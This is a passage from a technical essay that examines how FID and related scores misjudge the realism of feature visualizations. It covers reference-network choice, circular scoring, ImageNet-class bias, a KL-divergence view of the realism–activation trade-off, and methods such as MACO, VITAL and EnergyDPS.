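| MACO | 369.64 / 62.55 | 418.60 / 1.80 | 371.54 / 946.96 | 280.77 / 2318.90 |
| Fourier | 453.91 / 59.60 | 409.89 / 1.63 | 447.56 / 990.51 | 331.86 / 1983.09 |

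Most of the ranking survives the change of network. The table allows 28 comparisons between two methods on the same target network, and 24 of them have the same winner in both sets of features. The exceptions are:

- On DenseNet121, VITAL beats DeepInversion in ResNet50 features (79.40 against 93.26), but DeepInversion beats VITAL in DenseNet features (0.20 against 0.27).
- On ConvNeXt-base, MACO and Plug-In Inversion both beat Fourier in ResNet50 features, but both lose to it in ConvNeXt features.
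- On ViT-L-32, MACO beats Fourier in ResNet50 features (280.77 against 331.86) but loses in the target's features (2318.90 against 1983.09).

Whether MACO or Fourier scores better overall depends on the reference network. MACO scores better on four of the five target networks (including ResNet50) when the scores are computed with ResNet50 features, but on only two when they are computed with each target network's own features.

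### Which scores the main paper prints

The main paper has only one FID column. All 13 of its scores for targets other than ResNet50 match the supplement's target-network column, although according to the paper's paragraph on FID, the scores for all architectures use features from ResNet50's penultimate layer. For example, the main paper lists VITAL's score on ConvNeXt-base as 3.92, not 88.63, which is the score with ResNet50 features.

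Two other sentences in the paper fit the printed numbers. One introduces FID as a score on the "respected model", presumably meaning the respective model, and the other says that all the metrics before the CLIP test relied on the visualized model. The mention of ResNet50 is therefore probably left over from the other column.

The mix-up affects Görgün and colleagues' claim that VITAL's FID is over an order of magnitude better than that of other methods. With target-network features, the claim holds against MACO and Fourier on ConvNeXt-base and ViT-L-32. With ResNet50 features, their scores are at most about seven times VITAL's, and less than twice VITAL's on ViT-L-32.

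### Why the scale changes

A classifier usually computes its class scores from the last embedding $\phi(x)$ with a single linear layer, $W\phi(x) + b$. If we multiply every embedding by a constant $c$ and divide $W$ by $c$, the classifier makes exactly the same predictions. But the means in the FID formula grow by a factor of $c$ and the covariances by $c^2$, so

$$\mathrm{FID}_{c\phi} = c^2\,\mathrm{FID}_{\phi}.$$

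The size of an FID score thus depends on the scale of the reference network's embeddings, which has nothing to do with realism. MACO scores 1.80 on DenseNet121 and 2318.90 on ViT-L-32, a ratio of almost 1,300. Embedding values about 36 times larger on ViT-L-32 would be enough to produce this ratio. The number of features can't explain it, since both networks have 1,024 in their last layer.

MACO's images for DenseNet121 score worse than its images for ViT-L-32 (418.60 against 280.77) when both sets are compared in ResNet50 features, which put them on the same scale. The main table might suggest instead that the DenseNet121 images are far more realistic.

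Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, also warn against comparing values from different feature spaces. They scored faces generated by the GAN StyleGAN2 and got 5.30 with Inception-v3, 6.11 with ResNet-50, 2.76 with CLIP and 1.42 with SwAV, a network trained without labels. These differences come only from the choice of network. Dividing each score by a natural baseline from the same network would make the scores more comparable.

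### Why rankings reverse

Multiplying all scores by a constant can't change which method wins. Rankings reverse because networks give different weights to the same visual differences.

Suppose two methods make images that differ from photographs only in their average texture and average shape. Method A is off by 3 units in texture and 1 in shape, and method B by 1 in texture and 2 in shape. A network that weights both equally gives A a mean term of $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$ and B a mean term of $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, so B ranks higher. In another network, the texture feature is a fifth as large, so A gets $0.6^2 + 1^2 = 1.36$ and B gets $0.2^2 + 2^2 = 4.04$, and A ranks higher. The rankings differ only because the networks weight texture differently, and nobody chose those weights deliberately.

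Görgün and colleagues do not discuss why MACO and Fourier change places. The gap in target features on ConvNeXt-base is only 5%, but the reversal seems unlikely to be chance because it also occurs with the 1,024-pixel images. On those, MACO scores better than Fourier in ResNet50 features (495.69 against 529.33) and worse in ConvNeXt features (97.73 against 77.08).

Scores for synthetic textures disagree in a similar way. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* compares three ways of generating new patches of a photographed texture. For marble, three scores each rank a different method first. Diffusion sampling has the best FID, at 46.68 against 135.17 and 137.79 for the other two methods. A method that matches 512 learned statistics does best on DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgements. An older method that matches statistics of VGG19 does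 best on LPIPS, which compares images through the features of an ImageNet classifier. The networks may account for only part of the disagreement, because the formulas also differ. FID compares sets of images, while DreamSim and LPIPS compare pairs.

### Scoring a method in the features it matched

An FID score is circular if the method optimized its images to match the features the score measures. VITAL is a clear example, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is "aligned with our objective".

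With ResNet50, we can see exactly how. The network's last embedding contains the average of each channel over all positions in the final feature map. VITAL matches the sorted values in each channel to their average over 50 photographs, and sorting doesn't change a channel's average. If the match in the last block is perfect, then

$$\phi_c(x^*) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\phi_c(y_i)$$

for every channel $c$, where the $y_i$ are the 50 photographs. The visualization's embedding is the mean embedding of the photographs. A set of such images would have a mean term close to zero in ResNet50 features, whatever the images looked like. The real match is imperfect because VITAL also has to match earlier blocks.

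The method's settings also differ between networks. On DenseNet121, the final block has 100 times the weight of the others, which should bring the images especially close to photographs in the features used for FID. On ViT-L-32, the final block has a tenth of the weight of the others.

Circularity should make VITAL's lead larger in the target's features than in another network's, and it does on all four networks:

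| Target network | MACO's FID divided by VITAL's, ResNet50 features | The same ratio, target features |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base | 4.2 | 16.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| ViT-L-32 | 1.6 | 15.7 |

Small-sample bias could also explain part of this pattern. It adds to both methods' scores, which pulls their ratio towards 1, and it may be larger in ResNet50's 2,048 features than in the 1,024 of the other networks. A natural baseline for each network would help to separate the two causes. VITAL still has a clear lead in ResNet50 features on ConvNeXt-base and DenseNet121, where it made the images without using ResNet50. Those scores are better evidence of its realism than any in the main table's FID column.

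DeepInversion has the same problem because it matches the channel statistics stored in batch normalization layers. In the standard DenseNet121, one of these layers comes directly before the final averaging, so the method controls nearly the same quantities that FID measures. This may be why it beats VITAL on DenseNet121 when FID uses DenseNet features. DeepInversion also wins on ResNet50 when the target network supplies the features, and it loses in the one comparison that uses another network's features. These results fit the explanation, but there are only three of them. CLIP, which neither method used, also recognizes VITAL's images for DenseNet121 far more often than DeepInversion's.

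*What FID Hides* (2026) gives an extreme example of circular scoring. Starting from noise, the researchers adjusted the pixels of 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings approached those of ImageNet photographs. The images reached an FID of 24.7, less than half the 58.6 that real photographs scored against other real photographs (lower is better), yet nobody could recognize anything in them. They scored better than the photographs because the optimization fitted all 512 images jointly to the reference statistics, while a random set of photographs deviates from those statistics by chance.

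KID would not have revealed the problem, because it was practically zero for both the synthetic images and held-out photographs. Using a better formula with the same features is therefore not a reliable fix, although the paper's own alternative score, ZID, did show a large difference.

VITAL's images are far from this extreme, since people and CLIP can usually recognize them. The experiment shows only that a low FID in matched features is not evidence that the images are recognizable.

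The texture research found a milder version of this effect. The older VGG19 method matches the means and covariances of that network's hidden layers. Under LPIPS, its output was closer to a real crop than a second real crop was for seven of nine textures. Under DreamSim, the second real crop was closer for all nine. Circularity doesn't always distort a score, since DISTS also uses VGG features but placed the real crops closer for six textures, with two ties. The DISTS formula tolerates the normal variation between two samples of one texture, which may explain the better result.

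### Scoring images in the network they were made to excite

Scoring images in the target network is risky even for methods that only maximize activation and do not match natural features, because their images can exploit that network's weaknesses. If noise can raise the "tiger" output, it may do so by producing an embedding similar to that of a tiger. The noise would then get a good realism score in the target network because of the same weakness that produced it.

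*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* includes a direct search for such weaknesses. For each photographed texture, Zhao and Simoncelli looked for an image that matched the original's VGG19 statistics but differed from it as much as possible in their own model's statistics. The resulting images were full of harsh high-frequency noise, which is also a common fault in feature visualizations. When they added one statistic for high frequencies, the noise disappeared, but patches of stripes and changes in brightness replaced it in some textures. They then reversed the roles of the two models and found that their own model missed small oriented structures, so none of the feature sets caught everything.

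Activation maximization can also make the score in the target network worse. For a class output, the logit is $w^\top\phi(x) + b$, so the optimization pushes the embedding along $w$, and the logit keeps rising beyond the values that photographs produce. An image can end up far from the photographs in the target's features without moving farther from them in another network's features. Some networks normalize the embedding, which limits its length but not its direction.

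This could explain why MACO and Plug-In Inversion score almost the same on ViT-L-32 in ResNet50 features (280.77 and 270.20), but MACO scores about eight times worse in the target's features (2318.90 against 293.02). Plug-In Inversion minimizes cross-entropy, whose gradient fades once the network is confident, whereas MACO keeps raising the logit. The gap between the two methods also widens in target features on ViT-L-16 and DenseNet121. ConvNeXt-base fits this explanation less well, because MACO scores better than Plug-In Inversion there in both sets of features.

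The two effects work in opposite directions, so we can't correct a score computed in the target network by assuming that it overstates realism. The errors also don't cancel when we compare methods, because methods may differ in how much they exploit the network and how much they overshoot.

The plausibility score may have the same weakness, since its embeddings may come from the target network. If they do, it rates MACO, Fourier and CBR images using the same network they were optimized to activate. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which presents MACO as its own method, concedes that none of the three MACO scores is sufficient alone but argues that together they give a more complete evaluation. This is true only to the extent that their errors differ. FID uses an ImageNet classifier, the transferability score uses six more, and the plausibility score probably uses another, so agreement between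 them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent scores would be.

### Inception features and ImageNet classes

Using Inception-v3 as the reference network avoids both kinds of direct circularity, as long as it isn't also the target network. But its features come from training on ImageNet classes, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that this strongly affects FID.

Their main experiment improved FID without changing any image. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and gave each one a weight. They then adjusted the weights until the weighted mean and covariance of the Inception embeddings were as close as possible to those of real faces, and drew 50,000 images in proportion to the weights. The selected images looked no better than a random selection. These are the scores:

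| Reference network | Random faces | Selected faces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

The selection used only Inception features, yet more than half of the relative improvement carried over to ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. Very little carried over to CLIP. The results were similar on four other datasets, where FID fell by 42% to 72% when measured with Inception features and by 5% to 11% with CLIP features.

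Much of the improvement came from matching ImageNet classes. Inception-v3 has no class for faces, so it assigns them to classes such as "seat belt" and "bow tie". When the researchers selected faces only to match how often each class was the most likely one in real photographs, FID fell by 11.3%. Matching the combinations of several likely classes lowered it much further. The researchers also mapped which parts of an image influence FID most. In images of faces, these parts were mostly outside the face.

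These experiments concern generative models, and the problem may be smaller for class visualizations. ImageNet's classes describe faces poorly, but they are well suited to pictures that are meant to show those classes.

Both benchmarks visualize every class equally often, or nearly so. If Inception-v3 recognizes the images, their class frequencies will resemble ImageNet's, which should lower FID even if the images don't look natural. FID would then partly measure the same thing as recognition scores. But this can't be the main effect in the MACO benchmark, because MACO's images for ResNetV2 were the easiest for other classifiers to recognize, yet had the worst FID.

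A comparison of two GANs is even closer to feature visualization. A GAN's generator learns from a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell generated images from real ones. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator uses features from an ImageNet classifier, until its FID on faces was about the same as StyleGAN2's. But its faces were visibly more distorted, and its Fréchet distance in CLIP features was much worse. They think information about ImageNet classes leaked from the discriminator into the images. Feature visualizations in both benchmarks also get their training signal from an ImageNet classifier, so the same leak could make their FID too low.

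Shared ImageNet classes also weaken the evidence in the VITAL table. ResNet50 was not used to make the images for ConvNeXt-base, but both networks learned ImageNet classes, so a method that matches the features of one may gain some of the same advantage when scored with the other. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend confirming any improvement in FID with a network that was not trained on ImageNet. Neither benchmark does this for its distance scores.

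FID still has some use in the meantime. The same researchers consider large values a fairly reliable sign that training has failed, but think small values need care when two systems differ a lot. VITAL's lead over MACO on DenseNet121 (79.40 against 418.60) is probably too large to come from class frequencies alone, but the nine-point gap between MACO and Fourier on that network could easily come from them.

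### Human judgement and DINOv2

To find a better reference network, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared the scores with human judgement in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants on images from 41 generative models. In each trial, a participant saw one image, either generated or from the training data, and decided whether it was real. The share of wrong answers, called the human error rate, is higher for models that make more convincing images.

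The models covered four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces and bedrooms. FID correlated strongly with the human error rate only on CIFAR-10. Diffusion models fooled people most often on every dataset except faces, where they were level with GANs, but FID often ranked GANs higher.

The researchers then computed the same distance with eight other networks. The distance followed human judgement much better with DINOv2 ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer that learned from images without class labels. CLIP ViT-L/14 also did well, but the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32 did not. This matters a little here because Görgün and colleagues use CLIP ViT-B/32 for zero-shot accuracy, though choosing a class name is a different task from measuring distance.

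Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of an image influenced the Fréchet distance. Inception-v3 focused narrowly on a single object, and so did a large ConvNeXt, a newer ImageNet classifier trained on more classes. DINOv2 usually responded to the main objects and the rest of the scene.

The choice of network also mattered more than the choice of formula. With 50,000 images per model, the Fréchet distance, its extrapolation to infinitely many images and the kernel distance behind KID gave nearly the same ranking within each network. With 500 visualizations, KID would still have the advantage of being unbiased, but switching from FID to KID would not fix the larger problem of using Inception-v3. Precision did not consistently match human judgement, even in networks where the Fréchet distance did.

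Differences in diversity did not explain the disagreement between FID and human judges. FID also rewards variety, which people judging single images can't see, so Stein and colleagues measured diversity within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN, for example, matched the diversity of real images less well than most of the diffusion models but had a better FID.

This study makes DINOv2 a sensible reference network for feature visualizations, but it doesn't establish that DINOv2 would rank visualization methods correctly. The participants judged images that could pass for photographs. Almost nobody would mistake a MACO image for a photograph, so the human error rate would be close to zero for every method and couldn't be used to rank them. A validation study would need to have participants choose which of two visualizations looks more natural, and to test how DINOv2 responds to checkerboards, repeated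 eyes and unnatural colours, which good generative models rarely produce.

### One direction can dominate the distance

Even with a well-chosen network, a single number conceals which differences produced it. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* splits the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. As with the pile of sand, let $T(x)$ be the place to which the grain at $x$ moves. The contribution of a unit direction $w$ is the average squared movement along it:

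$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^\top(x - T(x))\right)^2\right].$$

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these contributions add up to the total.

Lee and Kim applied this to images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model, and compared them with COCO, a dataset of photographs of everyday scenes. The FID was 14.6. One of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24.0% of it, and the next two accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%.

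To interpret the main direction, they compared it with 24 photographic concepts described in words, such as a single clean subject versus a cluttered scene. It mostly matched simplicity of composition. The generated images tended to show one clear subject, while COCO photographs were busier. The third direction matched a group of ImageNet food classes, including Dungeness crab and mashed potato, which fits the findings of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues.

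Running the diffusion model for more steps improved its images according to ImageReward, a model that scores image quality, but made FID worse. The direction for simple composition accounted for about two thirds of the increase in FID.

The effect persisted in DINOv2 features, where the main direction again corresponded to simple composition and accounted for 14.0% of the distance. The direction matched the concept less closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.41 instead of 0.74. Agreement between two networks can therefore reflect a real difference between the images that has little to do with how natural each one looks.

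Composition could also affect the scores of feature visualizations. A typical VITAL image shows one object, while a typical MACO image repeats parts of the object across the frame. If ImageNet photographs are composed more like VITAL images, VITAL would have an advantage even if both methods produced equally natural textures. Nobody has yet applied the decomposition to feature visualizations. Doing so would show whether a method's lead comes mainly from composition, texture, colour or something else, although 500 images would give only a rough estimate of the required covariances.

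### What a defensible comparison needs

A comparison should use several reference networks, not including the target network. The images for each of the five target networks in the VITAL paper could be scored in the other four with little extra work, since the visualizations already exist. But all five networks learned ImageNet classes, so at least one reference network should be trained differently. DINOv2 has the best support from human judgement, and CLIP ViT-L/14 would be a useful second choice. Researchers can still report the score in the target network, which shows whether the images produce natural activations there, but they should label it as the target network's score.

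Whether a reference network is independent also depends on the visualization method. If a method uses CLIP to guide its images, CLIP is no longer an independent reference for scoring them. The same applies to any generator or feature extractor used in the optimization.

The paper should then name the layer, the version of the weights, how the network combines positions into one embedding, and any normalization. *Structured Visual Landscape* gives some of these details, naming the Inception-v3 layer and the software, TorchMetrics. Görgün and colleagues name the layer only for ResNet50. For a ViT, the embedding could be the special token used for classification or an average over all patches, and the two may give different rankings.

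Raw scores from different networks should never be averaged, because a network with large embeddings would dominate the average. In the VITAL table, the two ViTs would outweigh all the other networks if the target-network scores were added up. It is safer to rank the methods separately in each network and count a lead only if it holds when the reference network changes. If the order reverses, the paper should report the comparison as unresolved and show both scores.

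By this standard, VITAL's lead over MACO, Fourier and Plug-In Inversion holds on all four networks where two sets of features are available, though it has not yet been tested in DINOv2 features. The FID comparison between VITAL and DeepInversion on DenseNet121 is inconclusive. Neither MACO nor Fourier is consistently better than the other. MACO scores better in both sets of features on ViT-L-16, Fourier scores better in both on DenseNet121, and the order on ConvNeXt-base and ViT-L-32 depends on the reference network.

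## The trade-off between realism and activation

If someone picked 3,000 photographs at random from ImageNet and presented them as visualizations of a neuron, their FID would equal the natural baseline. But a reader would learn nothing about the neuron from them, and they would score just as well for any other unit. Scoring class by class helps only a little, because random photographs of tigers would get a good plausibility score for the "tiger" output without showing which features of a tiger the network uses.

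At the other extreme, unrestricted activation maximization produces noise that excites the unit very strongly. Practical methods lie between these extremes, and a method can move closer to the photographs simply by exciting the unit less. A realism score is therefore hard to interpret without the activation.

### What each part of MACO contributes

In an ablation on FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues removed MACO's components one after another and recorded the class logit and the realism scores. Each MACO row below also lacks the components removed in the rows above it.

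| Method | Plausibility score | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| also without random crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| also without added noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier, complete | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Without crops and noise, MACO's logit more than doubles and both realism scores get worse. Fel and colleagues describe this as an inherent trade-off and conclude that plausible images do not necessarily maximize the logit.

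The trade-off varies widely, though. Removing the crops worsens FID by about 29 points for each unit of logit gained, while removing the noise worsens it by only about 7. Noise probably limits the logit because it destroys patterns that depend on exact pixel values.

Removing crops raises MACO's logit from 5.05 to 8.18, but part of that rise may come from how the logit was measured rather than from giving up realism. With crops, MACO optimizes views that cover about a quarter of the image on average. Without them, it optimizes the whole image. If the logit was measured on the whole image, it is higher without crops partly because MACO optimized the same view that was measured.

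The table also doesn't include the logit for ordinary photographs. If FlexiViT gives a typical tiger photograph a "tiger" logit of 9, images from the complete version of MACO produce a lower logit than a photograph does. If the typical value is 4, even MACO's most realistic images produce a slightly higher logit than a photograph does.

One method can also score better than another on both realism and activation. The complete MACO has a better FID than the complete Fourier method (211.0 against 259.0), a better plausibility score and a higher logit (5.12 against 3.22), so its better FID did not come from lower activation.

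But without transformations, Fourier has a better FID than MACO (312.5 against 324.5) and a higher logit (12.4 against 11.7), although MACO keeps the better plausibility score. Fixing the frequency magnitudes was thus not enough to give MACO a better FID. MACO had the better FID only when it also used crops and noise, which differ from Fourier's ten transformations. To isolate the effect of the magnitudes, the ablation would have needed a version of Fourier with MACO's two transformations.

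### The smallest departure from natural images

How much realism does a given activation have to cost? Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, answer this for distributions of images instead of single images. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images, $q$ the distribution of images we show to explain a unit, and $s(x)$ the unit's activation on image $x$. Their measure of departure from natural images is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

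$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \int \bigl(\log q(x) - \log p(x)\bigr)\,q(x)\,dx.$$

It is zero when $q = p$ and grows as $q$ assigns more probability to images that are rare under $p$. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

Now require a mean activation of at least $m$ and look for the $q$ with the smallest divergence. The answer is the natural distribution with each image reweighted by an exponential of its activation:

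$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[e^{\beta s(x)}\right].$$

The number $\beta \ge 0$ controls how strongly activation counts. To see why no other distribution does better, note that $\log(q_\beta/p) = \beta s - \log Z(\beta)$. For any $q$, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\|q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z(\beta).$$

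The first term on the right cannot be negative, and $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ must be at least $m$, so every permitted $q$ has a divergence of at least $\beta m - \log Z(\beta)$. If we choose $\beta$ so that $q_\beta$ has a mean activation of exactly $m$, then $q_\beta$ is the only distribution that reaches this minimum.

If $m$ is no higher than the average activation over natural images, the solution is $\beta = 0$ and $q = p$, as with the random photographs. Above that level, a higher target requires a larger $\beta$. The minimum divergence from $p$ increases with $m$ at a rate of $\beta$, so each further unit of activation adds more divergence than the one before.

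The cost is easy to calculate if activations over natural images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $\log Z(\beta) = \beta\mu + \beta^2\sigma^2/2$, and reweighting moves the mean activation to $\mu + \beta\sigma^2$. Reaching $m$ therefore requires $\beta = (m-\mu)/\sigma^2$, and the cost is

$$\beta m - \log Z(\beta) = \frac{(m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

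Raising the mean activation by one standard deviation reduces realism by 0.5 nats, while raising it by three standard deviations reduces realism by 4.5 nats, nine times as much.

Selecting photographs whose activation exceeds a threshold is a more familiar way to raise the mean activation. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for the same mean activation, thresholding produces at least as large a KL divergence from the original distribution as reweighting does. In the Gaussian case, a threshold that raises the mean by one standard deviation gives a divergence of about 0.96 nats. For three standard deviations, only about one photograph in 280 passes the threshold, and the divergence is about 5.6 nats.

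Zhou and colleagues checked this on an artificial distribution of points in a plane, with scores from 0 to 8 and a natural mean of 4. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. At a required mean of 6, the total variation distance from the original was 0.418 for the thresholded distribution and 0.314 for the reweighted one. Raising the required mean by 0.08 also changed the thresholded distribution about twice as much as the reweighted one.

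The Gaussian assumption can be badly wrong for units that are usually silent. Suppose a unit has activation 10 on 1% of photographs and 0 on the rest. Showing only the photographs that activate it raises its mean activation from 0.1 to 10, with a KL divergence from the natural distribution of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. The Gaussian formula with the same mean and variance would give 49.5 nats. No reweighting of photographs can raise the mean above 10, so any image that activates the unit more strongly must lie outside the natural distribution.

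KL divergence also increases when the distribution of images changes without the images becoming less realistic. For a unit that detects burritos, $q_\beta$ would contain more photographs of burritos, all still natural. Its divergence from $p$ would be large only because most photographs show other things. FID against all of ImageNet would have the same problem, so a worse FID at high activation can mean that the images are more specific to the unit rather than less natural.

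Ordinary feature visualization maximizes $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, which finds the single highest point of a density proportional to $e^{s(x)-\lambda R(x)}$ rather than sampling from $q_\beta$. Zhou and colleagues point out that in high dimensions this peak can be very different from typical samples, for the same reason that an average embedding can lie far from every photograph. A single image also has an infinite KL divergence from any continuous distribution, so we cannot place MACO's images directly on the theoretical trade-off curve.

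### EnergyDPS

To sample from $q_\beta$ approximately, Zhou and colleagues replace $p$ with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Their method, EnergyDPS, starts from noise and repeats the following steps:

1. The diffusion model predicts the clean image $\hat{x}_0$ from the current noisy image $x_i$.
2. The target network computes the unit's activation $s(\hat{x}_0)$ on that prediction.
3. The sampler takes its usual step towards a less noisy image and adds a push proportional to $\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat{x}_0)$, which raises the activation.

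Exact sampling would require the ratio between the reweighted and natural distributions at every noise level. That ratio is unknown, and predicting it would require training a separate network for each unit and each value of $\beta$. EnergyDPS instead uses the gradient on the predicted clean image. It also stops applying this gradient whenever the activation exceeds a set cap, which prevents extreme activations but moves the samples further from the theoretical distribution.

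Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a convolutional version of DINOv3. The units they visualized were features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder, which learns to represent a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts the text prompt of a diffusion model until the generated images activate the unit. They tuned all three methods so that their images activated each feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activate it most.

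The table shows averages over 100 randomly chosen features with high activations. QualiCLIP and NRQM rate the quality of an image without a reference set. The raters saw four images at a time without the method's name and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept.

| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP (higher is better) | 0.4228 | 0.3259 | 0.5791 |
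| NRQM (higher is better) | 4.4869 | 6.7460 | 6.7821 |
| Four human raters, mean | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5.4 as rater | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite as rater | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The human averages here come from the four individual scores in the supplement. The main paper gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which match the averages of the first three raters only. EnergyDPS ranks first either way, because all six raters scored it highest. Its lead over MACO varied widely, however, from 2.90 against 2.77 for one rater to 3.57 against 1.02 for another.

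EnergyDPS's mean activation is only 2% below MACO's, so its better ratings did not come from exciting the units much less. This makes the comparison more informative than one with uncontrolled activations. The paper's text describes EnergyDPS's NRQM as comparable to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's, but the pattern in the numbers is the opposite, and its lead over DiffExplainer is negligible.

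The MACO baseline is also in doubt. The supplement describes it as optimizing pixels directly and expands the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization". The actual MACO keeps frequency magnitudes fixed and optimizes only phases. The description may be a mistake, but if it is accurate, the experiment compared EnergyDPS with something closer to CBR.

Neither quality score measures distance from natural images, and NRQM was designed for rating enlarged photographs. Scoring the same images with KID, or with a Fréchet distance computed from a suitable network's features, would connect the experiment to the benchmarks more directly. DINOv2 would be a poor choice, despite its agreement with human judgement, because its training resembles that of the target network.

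### What a learned prior adds to the score

The formula for $q_\beta$ shows why a learned prior improves realism scores whatever the unit encodes. With a generator's distribution $p_\theta$ in place of $p$,

$$\log q_\beta(x) = \log p_\theta(x) + \beta s(x) - \log Z(\beta).$$

Only $s(x)$ depends on the unit. The term $\log p_\theta(x)$ favours images like the generator's training photographs, whether the unit detects tigers, detects checkerboard noise or has random weights. At $\beta = 0$ the generator produces ordinary samples, which have an excellent FID but are no more informative about the unit than the random photographs.

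Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of their benchmark, arguing that they will "inevitably" get better FID and plausibility scores. That claim is a little too strong, since a poorly steered generator can still produce bad images, and DiffExplainer had the lowest QualiCLIP score in the DINOv3 experiment despite using a diffusion model. But the exclusion is reasonable, because a good score would mostly be evidence about the generator.

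Applied strictly, the argument would also count against MACO, whose fixed magnitudes are an average over natural images. But it applies less strongly, because an average spectrum contains no objects and so can't turn a vague response to fur into an image of a complete dog.

Zhou and colleagues guided EnergyDPS with both a unit's activation and CLIP's similarity to a fixed text prompt. Across four images with activations between 16.1 and 17.7, the CLIP similarity rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed substantially. Images that look very different can therefore activate a unit almost equally, so something other than the unit's activation must determine which one appears. In this experiment it was the prompt, but in ordinary use of EnergyDPS it is the diffusion model's preference for common photographs.

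A prior can also stop a method from exciting the unit at all. DEXTER, which searches for prompts made of actual words, reached an activation of only 1.4 on one feature, where the other methods reached about 15. If no phrase describes what the feature detects, a generator controlled by phrases may never produce it, even though the images could still get a good realism score.

Zhou and colleagues defend natural images as a reference because people can understand them and the network learned from them. They acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural evidence the network relies on. For a checkerboard detector, EnergyDPS might produce tiled floors and chessboards, which would look better than a bare checkerboard but add objects unrelated to what the unit detects.

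Researchers could measure the prior's contribution by scoring the generator's images with the guidance switched off. If FID is 30 without guidance and 35 with it, the prior accounts for the low score. The useful result would be how much activation rose as FID worsened by five points. Researchers could also guide the generator with randomly chosen units. If their visualizations look equally natural, realism is not evidence that the method found what the intended unit detects.

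### More realistic images with a smaller effect

Two methods that share a generator can still balance realism and activation differently. Vis-Lens and BrainACTIV, the photo-editing methods from *Structured Visual Landscape*, pass their edited CLIP embeddings to the same frozen diffusion model. BrainACTIV moves the embedding along a straight line to raise a brain region's activity and in the opposite direction to lower it. Vis-Lens first learns a space with separate centres for images that raise and lower activity, then moves the photograph towards one of them.

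Each cell below gives the result for Vis-Lens, then for BrainACTIV. Changes in activity are standardized, so a change of 1 is roughly one standard deviation of the region's normal response.

| Brain region | FID | Change when raising activity | Change when lowering activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TE2p | 172.71 / 225.77 | 0.242 / 0.207 | −0.136 / 0.149 |
| IP0 | 173.34 / 213.17 | 0.498 / 0.463 | −0.699 / 0.186 |
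| IP1 | 178.01 / 200.14 | 0.153 / 0.044 | −0.073 / 0.092 |
| OFA | 173.66 / 216.15 | 1.052 / 1.155 | −0.660 / 0.213 |
| FFA | 153.70 / 256.44 | 0.891 / 0.976 | −0.580 / −0.484 |
| EBA | 137.33 / 188.59 | 0.963 / 1.160 | −0.810 / −0.669 |
| OPA | 166.01 / 225.37 | 0.699 / 0.699 | −0.824 / −0.172 |

For FFA, a region that responds strongly to faces, Vis-Lens has a much better FID than BrainACTIV but raises activity 9% less. OFA and EBA show the same pattern. Judged by FID alone, Vis-Lens would be the better choice for all three regions, even though BrainACTIV's images activate them more. There is no trade-off for TE2p, IP0 and IP1, where Vis-Lens does better on both measures.

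The smaller increase in activity probably does not explain FFA's better FID. If FFA's responses were Gaussian, raising activity by 0.891 would require a KL divergence of at least about 0.40 nats, and raising it by 0.976 would require at least about 0.48. This difference seems too small to account for more than 100 points of FID.

FID and the increase in activity are also measured on different images, since half of the 2,000 images pooled for FID were made to lower activity. Vis-Lens lowers FFA's activity more than BrainACTIV does, so the gap in activity between images made to raise it and images made to lower it is almost the same for both methods, at 1.47 and 1.46. Vis-Lens therefore seems to get more realistic images from edits of similar overall strength. Separate FIDs for the two halves would show whether this also holds for the images made to raise activity.

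Nobody showed the generated images to people in a scanner, so all these activities are predictions from a model of the brain's responses. An image could exploit errors in that model, as an adversarial pattern exploits errors in a classifier.

### Comparing methods at matched activation

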